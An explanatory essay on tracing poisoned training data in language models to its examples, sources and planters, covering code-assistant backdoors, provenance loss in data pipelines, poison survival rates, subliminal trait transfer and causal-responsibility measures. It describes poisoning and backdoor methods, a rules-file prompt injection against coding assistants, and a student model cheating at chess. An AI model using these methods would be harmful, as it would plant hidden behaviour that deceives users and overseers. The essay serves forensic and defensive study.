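# Tracing malicious training data to its source when public and private data are mixed

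## What has to be traced, and the links between a bad output and a culprit

Tracing malicious training data means working backwards from a trained model's harmful output to the training examples that taught the model to produce it, then to where those examples came from, and finally to whoever put them there. A typical case starts with a coding assistant, a model that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. The programmer is writing Python that fetches a web page, and the assistant suggests `requests.get(..., verify=False)`. The code runs, but `verify=False` turns off the check that the server is the real one, so an attacker between the two machines can impersonate the server and read the traffic. The programmer reports the suggestion, and the company that built the assistant wants to know who planted it.

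Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) staged this incident experimentally in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. They mixed 20 doctored files into 80,000 ordinary Python files from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and trained an assistant on the mixture. The simplest of the eight attacks they tried made the assistant propose the insecure call on 89% of the prompts meant to elicit it. This percentage, called the attack success rate, is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

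### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning is placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training process or the model itself. An investigator will not find model poisoning by searching the training data.

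A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels. In one attack that Gao and colleagues tested, it is an unremarkable comment line in the code. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The prompt in a user's report may be the first evidence of it.

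A trigger can look ordinary. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) used places where programmers already make a security decision, such as choosing an encryption mode. Its attacks taught models to suggest ECB, an old mode that leaks information about the contents because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. One attack raised the probability that ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100% across all the code tested. Another targeted a single software project and raised the probability to 73% inside that project. The model almost never put ECB first elsewhere, so very few people would be in a position to report the backdoor.

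### How training turns examples into behaviour

A language model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions. Training adjusts them. The training program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and has the model predict each one, for instance the next word of a text or the next symbol of a program. A score called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Finally it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

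new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The process then repeats with the next batch. Training usually starts with a huge general collection (pre-training), followed by a shorter round on more specialised data (fine-tuning), and the mechanism is the same in both.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes each example's gradient as the update the model would make by training on that example. A file containing `verify=False` shifts the weights slightly towards predicting `verify=False` in similar contexts. These shifts add up across many files that share a cue and a payload, and the rest of the data does little to undo the association.

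The trace is also hard because the finished weights are the accumulated result of every training step, and nothing in them records which example contributed what. Even a small research model takes many steps. The one that Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained for *From Behavior to Provenance* took 30,000, with four examples in each batch, so each of its 5,000 examples was used about 24 times. The training program has each example's gradient available during the step but then discards it, as Nautiyal (2026) notes in *Traceprop*. Poisoning also works as a group effect, as Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Poison Forensics*, an early system for tracing poison after an attack. If an investigator removes one planted file of twenty, the backdoor may well survive, which makes it look as if that file played no part.

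### Three links, three kinds of evidence

The company's question, who planted this, is really a chain of separate questions:

1. From output to examples: which training examples made the model propose `verify=False`?
2. From examples to source: where did the company obtain those examples? A source can be a web page, a code repository, a data vendor or a user account.
3. From source to actor: which person or organisation created the malicious data or inserted it there?

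Tracing the output to the training examples requires the model, the training data and the report of what went wrong. In principle the company can do this in-house. It might retrain the model without the suspected files and see whether the behaviour goes away, or estimate the result, since retraining a large model is expensive. Gao and colleagues assume that even the gradients are no longer available by then, and work only from the training files and the reported completion.

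None of that shows where a file came from. For that the company needs provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it before training. Shan and colleagues state that their system finds poisoned examples, but that only metadata or logs can trace those examples to a source or to the weak spot where someone slipped them in. Nautiyal reviews the main programs for estimating which examples mattered and finds that none of them connects to records of data origin. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to build this connection into the model by training it to associate its responses with tags that indicate the responsible dataset. That would help, but a dataset can hold the work of thousands of contributors, so the tag may not identify who supplied the bad data.

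After finding the source, investigators still have to identify the actor behind it. A repository belongs to an account, whose owner may have written the bad file, copied it in good faith, or lost the password to someone else. Schuster and colleagues point out that attackers can use fake accounts to make a repository look popular, and that online services sell such popularity. To find out who is behind an account, investigators need login and payment records, testimony and sometimes a court order. They can't get this evidence by analyzing the model's weights.

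So the company could identify all twenty files exactly and still not know which source supplied them, if identical copies sat in a public archive and in a vendor's private collection and nobody had logged which copy went into training. It might also learn that one of its vendors sold tampered data to another customer. That would be a good reason to examine the vendor's files, but it wouldn't show that those files produced this output.

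### Provenance is not attribution

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists three things an attribution has to specify: the behaviour to explain, the data to credit, and the measure of influence. For the coding assistant, the behaviour could be the probability of `verify=False` after the trigger. The data could be single files or everything from one repository. This choice matters because a repository can be decisive even when no single file in it is.

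The most direct measure is the change in behaviour when the data is left out of training. Bouadi and colleagues define it, for a group of examples S, as

influence of S = average over training runs of [behaviour of the model trained on everything − behaviour of the model trained on everything except S]

Both models in each pair start from the same random conditions, so that the missing data accounts for the difference.

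Provenance and attribution are easy to confuse, because it is natural to suspect that a file from a suspicious place caused the bad output. Bouadi and colleagues tested how far the two agree. They trained a small model to make predictions from tables, using 5,000 artificial tasks and a record of exactly how each one was generated. Some tasks contained a "shortcut", a misleading clue that happens to correlate with the right answer. The researchers used several attribution methods to rank the tasks by how much they contributed to the model's handling of shortcuts, then removed the top-ranked tasks and retrained the model.

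TracIn, a gradient-based method, was best at picking out tasks of the matching origin. Shortcut tasks appeared in its top 5% at 1.81 times their normal rate, compared with 1.60 times for a method based on influence functions, which also uses gradients. But the influence-function method was better at finding the shortcut tasks that affected the model's score. Removing its top picks among the shortcut tasks lowered the score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.030 more than removing random shortcut tasks did, compared with 0.023 more for TracIn's picks.

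These differences are small and come from a small model that no one attacked, so I would not choose an attribution method based on them. They do show that an origin record can't replace a causal test.

### What the answer is for

How far investigators have to trace the data depends on their goal. To remove the poison, they need to find only the poisoned examples. When Gao and colleagues removed the files flagged by their tracing tool, CodeTracer, the attack success rate fell to 3% or lower in every case. To close the entry point, investigators also need to find the source. Shan and colleagues mention dropping an unreliable data vendor or securing a breached server. Investigators also need the source to warn others. Developers often select code repositories by popularity, so several companies may have trained on the same bad one, and a list of bad files is not much use to them without a location.

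Holding someone responsible requires identifying the actor. Shan and colleagues argue that doing so would also deter attacks, because an attacker must escape the trace every time, while investigators need to succeed only once. This argument seems right for a named vendor under contract, but it is weaker for an anonymous account that its owner can quickly abandon.

### Wrongly accused and missed

Mistakes do more harm as the trace moves towards a person. A company can delete forty harmless files from a collection of 80,000 without anyone noticing, but accusing forty innocent programmers of sabotage would be a disaster. Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, so low precision means many wrong accusations. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that get flagged, so low recall means many are missed, and perhaps that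 an accomplice escapes.

The `verify=False` experiment shows that precision can be low even when recall and the false positive rate, the figures papers tend to headline, look nearly perfect. In the simplest attack, CodeTracer missed about 1% of the 20 planted files, averaged over repeated trials, and flagged 26 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate of about 0.03%. Only about 20 of the roughly 46 flagged files were therefore planted, a precision of about 43%. Under another attack in the same setting, it flagged 72 clean files, and precision fell to about 22%.

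Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when poison is this rare. In a related test, a simpler method that gives a language model all the candidate files at once sorted 79,988 of 80,020 files correctly (99.96%) but missed 17 of the 20 planted ones.

CodeTracer's list is still very useful, since a person can read 46 files in an afternoon. But the files on it are only suspects, and most of them are not culprits.

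### Poisoning has to be shown

Insecure suggestions often come from code that nobody tampered with, although the discussion so far has assumed an attacker. Schuster and colleagues chose their insecure suggestions partly because programmers already make these mistakes. SSLv3, an obsolete security protocol, was the default in parts of Python's library until 2016 and remains common in older code, so an assistant can learn to suggest it from files that nobody tampered with. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) points out that the three patterns used to test CodeTracer are also common in benign code, and that a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include such lookalikes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that bad completions have other causes but set those aside, so their accuracy figures apply only when poisoning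 is taken as given.

Harmless-looking data can do damage too. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 100 benign examples, many of them lists and maths questions, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Attacks on the model's safety training then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. If a company picked up such examples by accident, a perfect trace would find the true cause of the damage but no culprit.

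The cause of a bad output may also lie outside training. Coding assistants read configuration files in the project they are working on, and researchers at Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in one of these files. Two popular assistants followed the instructions, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. Tracing an output to text in the model's input is a separate problem with its own tools, such as *AttnTrace* (2025). Gao and colleagues and Shan and colleagues also warn of fake reports of bad outputs, called "false flag" reports, which an attacker designs to lead the trace to someone innocent. Both groups recommend that a person review the result.

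A decent case for poisoning needs more than a match between the bad output and some files. The bad suggestion should depend on the trigger, so it should mostly disappear when the investigator deletes the suspicious comment from the prompt. It should also disappear when the company retrains the model without the flagged files. Neither test separates malice from carelessness, but the files themselves may help. A careless programmer has no reason to hide a bad habit, whereas some of the planted files in Gao and colleagues' experiments omit the name of the library they misuse and construct it at run time from numeric character codes.

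## How data enters a training set and loses its origin

Once investigators have a list of suspect files, they need to know how those files got into the training set. Suppose someone comments on a blog article about fetching web pages and recommends `verify=False`. Two other sites republish the article with its comments, and a company later trains a coding assistant on web text that contains one of the three pages. Before training, the text passes through a crawler, text extraction, deduplication, filters and sometimes a rewriting model. A final program mixes it with the other training data and converts it into numbers. Engineers design these steps to save storage and improve the model, but information about where the text came from is gradually lost in the process.

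### Crawling and text extraction

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves them. Instead of running their own, many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly publishes snapshots of the web. The record of origin is most complete at this stage. *TxT360*, an open training corpus of about 5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), stores each page's web address, the time of the crawl and the path of the archive file that holds the original. An investigator can use these to retrieve the page as the crawler saved it, even if the site has since disappeared. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar minimum record of address, crawl time, language and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text).

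None of these fields identifies the person who wrote the comment, because the address belongs to the blog.

Text extraction further obscures who wrote what. The crawler saves the page's HTML, which usually marks comments as separate from the blog post. Extraction discards menus and layout and returns plain text, so a comment becomes another paragraph of the blog. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on a private site. The commenter's display name came through as an ordinary line of text above the comment, which is of limited use when people can choose any name. The blog's server may have logged more about the commenter, but the crawler never receives those logs.

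Advertisements are a much less likely way for malicious data to enter a training set. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the advertiser's content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

Private material starts out with different records. The table lists the records each kind of source can leave, but contracts and deletion rules determine how much remains when an investigator asks.

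| Source | What it can leave behind | Where the trail tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages | Address, crawl time, place in the archive, sometimes a hash | The author, above all on pages that accept comments |
| Licensed archives | Contract, delivery date, the publisher's article number and byline | Copies of the same article on the public web |
| Vendor datasets | Invoice, batch number, file hashes | The vendor's own suppliers and contractors |
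| User logs | Account, time, the full conversation | The person behind the account; text the user pasted from elsewhere |
| Internal documents | File path, version history, employee account | Text that an employee copied in from outside |

Private sources can bring an investigator closer to a person than the web does, but usually only the data's holder can examine them. Private sources aren't necessarily safer, either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that companies often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web.

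### Which copy survives deduplication

The web contains many copies of the same text, which *LLM360 K2* (2025) attributes to crawlers returning to the same pages, users reposting articles they like, and some templates appearing millions of times. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted 139 million documents in The Pile that have exactly the same text as at least one other, forming 64.6 million clusters. The Pile is an older open corpus whose makers deliberately repeated some sources.

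Developers remove duplicate documents so that models train more efficiently and memorise less. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model and its data, deduplication reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. For *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, the developers first dropped documents with repeated web addresses, which removed 53.2% of documents, and then those with identical text, which removed 14.9% of the rest. The second step matters for tracing origin because it reduces a news article that appeared in several online newspapers to a single document.

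Dolma's developers used a Bloom filter to find duplicates. This is a compact table that shows whether an item has probably come up before. The table holds no addresses and no pointer to the earlier item, so when a second newspaper's copy of an article arrives, the program drops it without recording which page it matched.

Which copy of a page survives depends on the deduplication procedure. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) kept the most recently crawled copy and removed older ones, and fewer than 20% of the pages crawled around 2020 survived. Under that rule, a site that republished a blog article could easily replace the original blog in the record, and investigators would begin by questioning a site that had only copied the article.

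Inexact copies are harder to catch. A common method, MinHash, breaks each document into short fragments and computes a set of hash values from them. It does this in such a way that two documents agree on any one value with probability *s*, the number of fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two together. The program sorts the values into *r* groups of *b* values each and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on every value in at least one group:

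chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

The Japanese corpus used *b* = 20 and *r* = 40, so two pages that overlap by 80% have only about a 37% chance of matching. If a site trims the article and adds its own text, its version may therefore stay in the training set under the site's address, next to the original.

Deduplication can also remove parts of documents. Dolma's third deduplication step removed 18.7% of paragraphs, and *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests a variant that keeps exactly one occurrence of each repeated passage. The comment might then survive on one page while the other two pages stay in the corpus without it. An investigator who checked those two on the live web would see the comment and could wrongly conclude that those pages had supplied it.

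Few of the documented pipelines keep the addresses of the copies they discard. *TxT360* comes fairly close, because it stores the number of copies and the crawls they came from. One document in its description had 166 copies in 57 crawls, but the record gives only one address. For some documents, even the list of crawls is partly "unknown" because the developers didn't record it in the early stages and later decided that rerunning the process would take too many resources. The xGen-small developers also count the domains each document appeared on to help judge its popularity, but this count doesn't identify the sources.

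At least one public web collection, with about 365 million records, keeps duplicates and gives each record its own address, a cluster number and a flag that shows whether the deduplicated version includes it. Existing tools make this easy enough. For example, the documentation for NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's data-processing software, shows how to identify duplicates without removing them. Even a full list of addresses would not settle how to divide responsibility among the copies.

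Some developers deliberately keep some duplicates. FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, is deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls, because models trained on the fully deduplicated version performed worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media articles that inherits this choice, therefore contains 118 million articles but only 58 million unique web addresses. The repeats are useful for tracing. If the blog page appears in two crawls and only the later copy contains the comment, someone added the comment between the crawls. Graf and colleagues suggest making this comparison before training to flag risky pages. But repetition doesn't always mean that a text came from several places, since some pipelines keep one copy and then repeat it to restore its weight in the training data.

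### Pages that change after someone lists them

A recorded address can also be correct even though the domain has changed owners. Some datasets are only lists of addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately, perhaps years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that many of the listed domains had expired, and that an attacker who bought one could decide what later users received. For $60, the researchers could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets examined. Earlier work had found that 0.01% was enough for some attacks.

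Wikipedia moderators revert most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when Wikipedia makes its periodic copy stays in that copy. A reader who later checks the live article sees nothing wrong.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size at the time. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, in which the maintainer publishes a hash of each item and the downloading program compares it with the hash of the item it receives. An image that its owner has innocently resized also fails the check. A failed check shows that the content changed after listing, but investigators still need ownership records from the day of the download to find out who controlled the domain then.

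### How much planted text gets through

Filtering removes even more than deduplication. The Olmo 3 team used simple rules to cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion before removing any duplicates. Filtering doesn't change the records of the documents it keeps. But filters generally keep or remove whole documents, so a comment planted on a respectable article's page can get through with the article.

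Graf and colleagues measured this route with a method they call HALFLIFE, which estimates the probability that text planted on a web page ends up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They didn't post anything on real sites. Instead they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with test text and ran the pages through a standard extraction program, which preserved 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data: 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. The estimate is the product of the three stages:

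0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference between these pages and those with planted text significant, so the filters were not singling out the planted text.

Even a 0.13% chance could matter, because an attacker may not need many successes. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly scattered poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

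If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 web pages to get 250 comments through. About 6,500 of the pages would accept a comment, about 4,600 of those comments would survive extraction, and about 250 would pass the filters.

The attacker would own none of these pages. Investigators who found all 250 documents could end up with the addresses of 250 unconnected site owners, whose only role was to allow comments. Similar wording or timing across the comments would probably be a better lead than the addresses.

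The 190,000 figure is an extrapolation and could be far off. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Sites may also block automated comments in ways an archived page doesn't show, and a company with stricter filters than Olmo 3's would let fewer comments through.

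It is also unclear whether the effect would last. Developers normally give a pre-trained (base) model further training on conversations and safety before release, a stage called post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Graf and colleagues tested a similar question, using comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When such text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, their largest base model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the rates were 53.6% and 51.3%.

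Other backdoors last much better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in models that were later trained as agents, which carry out commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text and left all later training clean. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. For 92.7% of test prompts, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

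These results also show that 250 documents is not a universal threshold. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run with the rarer trigger. With the ordinary trigger, success rose with model size across the range they tested, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, so larger models may need fewer poisoned documents. The attack's normal appearance should worry an investigator more. The most effective poison consisted of varied, plausible technical prose, and the trigger could occur naturally in a victim's own request. A user who reported the incident might not know which part of the prompt set it off.

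### Rewriting by a model

Developers increasingly use language models to rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. This removes the original wording from the training set, and matching that wording is the easiest way to trace a training example to a web page.

Rewriting documents with a model removes some kinds of poison far more often than others. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds into web documents and had a model rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents. Gibberish like that used in Souly and colleagues' attack survived in 1.2%, and text that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. The fourth kind paired a trigger string with harmful answers. The answers survived in 70.0% of cases but the trigger in 6.7%, so the rewriting would have broken most of these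 backdoors while leaving most of the harmful answers in the data.

Rewriting therefore protects reasonably well against strange strings but poorly against false claims. The claims that survive are harder to trace because they have been reworded, so a search for the original comment finds nothing.

Developers can choose to preserve the link to the page. One part of *TxT360* appends model-written questions and answers to each document and keeps the original record, including the address. Another part adds summaries of linked articles to each Wikipedia article, so a single document contains text from many pages. An investigator would then need a record for each passage and the name and version of any model that wrote part of the text.

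### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers, and it sometimes came to favour the same animal even though the lists never mentioned one.

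A model can also pass a backdoor to another model through the data it generates. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student model on number sequences from the teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names, although it had seen neither names nor French during that training. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training.

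These two students learned from more than the visible numbers. At each step they learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the token the teacher chose. A company can supply those probabilities when it trains one of its own models on another, but a stranger who posts text on the web can't. Text alone can still pass on some traits. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student only on the teacher's written answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers scored 26.6%.

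Early results suggested that transfer required teacher and student to come from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, but it was much weaker. Among students that favoured the target animal more than any control did, the median gain in the probability of naming that animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the signal depends partly on internal features specific to the model that produced the data.

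Researchers still dispute the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

In their most troubling result for tracing, they replaced the teacher's number sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. The students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. In such a case, the cause is a slight statistical tilt across thousands of lines, and no single line reveals it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, likewise conclude that ordinary inspection of the data would miss the signal, though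 they see some promise in examining gradients.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a trait similar but not identical to its teacher's, so a search for data about the reported behaviour may start from the wrong trait. Rewriting the data doesn't reliably remove a hidden trait. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that a hidden preference survived the paraphrasing of every training example and passed between different families of models.

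When a model generated the suspect data, investigators need more than a record naming that model. The person responsible may have poisoned that model's own training data, and investigators then have to trace that data too, often at another company.

### Mixing and splitting into tokens

Just before training, developers combine their sources. *DunbaaBERT* (2026), which presents a language model for Urdu, merged text from several web collections, Wikipedia and a translation dataset. It removed identical lines, which reduced the text from 22.3 gigabytes to 17, and shuffled the remaining documents. Before the shuffle, a document's position in the file could have hinted at which collection it came from. Shuffling removes this clue because it deliberately breaks up long runs of text from one source, which can distort training.

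The final step, which the DunbaaBERT paper calls binarisation, turns the text into a file of numbers. A program splits each document into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so `verify=False` becomes a few integers. Developers commonly join all the documents into one long sequence and cut it into pieces of equal length, so a piece may begin in the middle of a cookery page and end in the middle of the blog article. The training program needs only the numbers, and unless someone adds an identifier, nothing in the file links the text to a web address.

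Developers can prevent this loss with an index that links each position in the sequence to a document number, and each document number to its stored address, crawl time and hash. The index is small compared with the text. Its entries are only as trustworthy as the people who write them, so some proposals call for signed records. Without an index, investigators have to turn the sequence back into words and search the earlier files for a match. If all three copies of the blog article are still in those files, the search will return all three without showing which one the model learned from.

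## Which source is the cause when several carry the same data

Investigators who find every copy of the poisoned data may still be unable to name one source as the cause, because the sources together may have supplied more than the attack needed. Suppose a backdoor forms once a training set contains 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If a private vendor supplied 200 poisoned documents and three public forums supplied 100 each, the training set contains 500, twice the number needed.

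Four measures of each source's part in this give different answers, because they answer different questions.

| Measure | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out influence | 0 for every source | Would the backdoor be absent if the company had left out only this source? |
| Group removal | The backdoor needs either the vendor and one forum, or all three forums | Which sources would the company have had to leave out together? |
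| Shapley value | 1/2 for the vendor, 1/6 for each forum | What share of the effect belongs to each source? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 for all four | How close did this source come to being decisive? |

### Leaving out one source or several

Leave-one-out influence compares the model's behaviour with and without a single source. The behaviour counts as 1 if the backdoor forms and 0 if it doesn't. Removing the vendor leaves 300 poisoned documents, and removing any one forum leaves 400. Both numbers exceed 250, so the backdoor still forms. The influence of every source is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, which, taken literally, means that none of them caused the backdoor.

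*Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, because other examples still carry whatever they share with it. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), a proposal for pricing data, describes the simplest case, in which two sellers offer identical data. Leave-one-out then gives each seller's data a value of zero, however useful the data is.

The measure can also do badly when the data isn't identical. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) used it to look for mislabelled training examples in three datasets, each with a different kind of model. It worked reasonably well for one model, but about as well as inspecting examples at random for the other two.

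Group removal leaves out several sources at once, and *STRIDE* (2026) treats leave-one-out as the special case of a group with one member. In the example, leaving out either the vendor and any one forum or all three forums reduces the count to 200 documents, and the backdoor doesn't form. Leaving out only two forums leaves 300 documents, so the backdoor still forms.

This is the right measure for planning a repair, but it requires retraining, and each set needs more than one retrained model because training is random. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the leave-one-out effects of just 50 examples in a training set of 1,024 short texts. This took 2,550 training runs, because the full model and the 50 models that each lacked one example were all trained with 50 random seeds. Four sources allow only 16 combinations, so retraining on all of them is feasible for a small model. For a large one, investigators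 usually have to estimate influence instead.

### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a joint effort. Imagine adding the sources to the training set one at a time. Each source gets credit for the change it makes when it arrives, and the Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

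Shapley value of a source = average over all orders of [effect with this source and those before it − effect with only those before it]

In the example, the source that takes the count to 250 or more gets all the credit for that order. The vendor is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or fourth:

- If it arrives first, the count goes from 0 to 200, and no backdoor forms.
- If it arrives second, the count goes from 100 to 300, and the vendor completes the backdoor.
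- If it arrives third, the count goes from 200 to 400, and the vendor completes it again.
- If it arrives fourth, the forums have already supplied 300, and the vendor changes nothing.

The vendor is therefore decisive in half of the orders, so its value is 1/2. The values must add up to the total effect of 1, and the three forums are interchangeable, so each forum's value is 1/6.

Ghorbani and Zou applied this method to training data. They showed that, up to a constant factor, it is the only one that meets three conditions: data that never changes the result gets zero value, data that always contributes equally gets equal value, and values for separate performance scores add up. Their method can treat one example or a whole collection as a source, and they used it to value patient data from 22 British health centres. They also stress that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm,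 the performance measure and the rest of the training data. With different forums, the vendor would therefore have a share other than 1/2 for the same 200 documents.

### The degree of responsibility

Philosophers of causation have long known that "it would not have happened otherwise" is too strict a test when there are several sufficient causes. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a graded measure for such cases. It builds on a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which lets an investigator change some other facts before asking whether the suspected cause makes a difference. The degree of responsibility is

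1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the suspected cause decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote matters. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed it. Each voter's responsibility for the 11–0 win is therefore 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

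Leaving out one forum makes the vendor decisive. The backdoor still forms with the remaining 400 documents, but removing the vendor too leaves only 200, which is too few. So N = 1 and the vendor's responsibility is 1/2. Leaving out the vendor makes each forum decisive, because the three forums then supply 300 documents and losing any one of them prevents the backdoor. N is again 1, so each forum's responsibility is also 1/2, even though it supplied half as many documents as the vendor.

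These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares. Each one reflects how many other sources would have to be removed before this source became decisive. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) applies the measure to database records and explains that a record has more responsibility when it needs fewer other records to produce the result.

A drawback for tracing is that extra poison lowers every source's score. If a fourth forum had supplied another 100 documents, two other sources would have to be missing before any source became decisive, and all five would have a responsibility of 1/3. An attacker can therefore reduce each source's score by posting in more places, even though doing so makes the attacker no less guilty.

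### When the backdoor forms gradually

The example assumes that a backdoor is absent at 249 documents and complete at 250, which is unrealistic. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, and other attacks succeed on some prompts and fail on others.

Suppose instead that the attack success rate is 0% without poison, 5% with 100 documents, 40% with 200, 80% with 300, 90% with 400 and 95% with 500. These figures are invented. The leave-one-out influence of the vendor is then 95 − 80 = 15 percentage points, and that of each forum is 95 − 90 = 5 points. None of the influences is zero any more, but the four still add up to only 30 of the 95 points. For the Shapley value, the vendor adds 40, 75, 50 or 15 points, depending on whether zero, one, two or three forums are added before it. The average is 45, which leaves about 17 points for each forum.

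The degree of responsibility can only be calculated for a yes-or-no event, so the investigator has to choose the success rate at which a backdoor counts as working. With a cut-off of 50%, all four sources still have a responsibility of 1/2. With a cut-off of 85%, the vendor becomes decisive on its own and has a responsibility of 1, while the forums stay at 1/2. I would want to know who chose the cut-off, and why, before relying on the number in a dispute.

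### How copying and splitting change the shares

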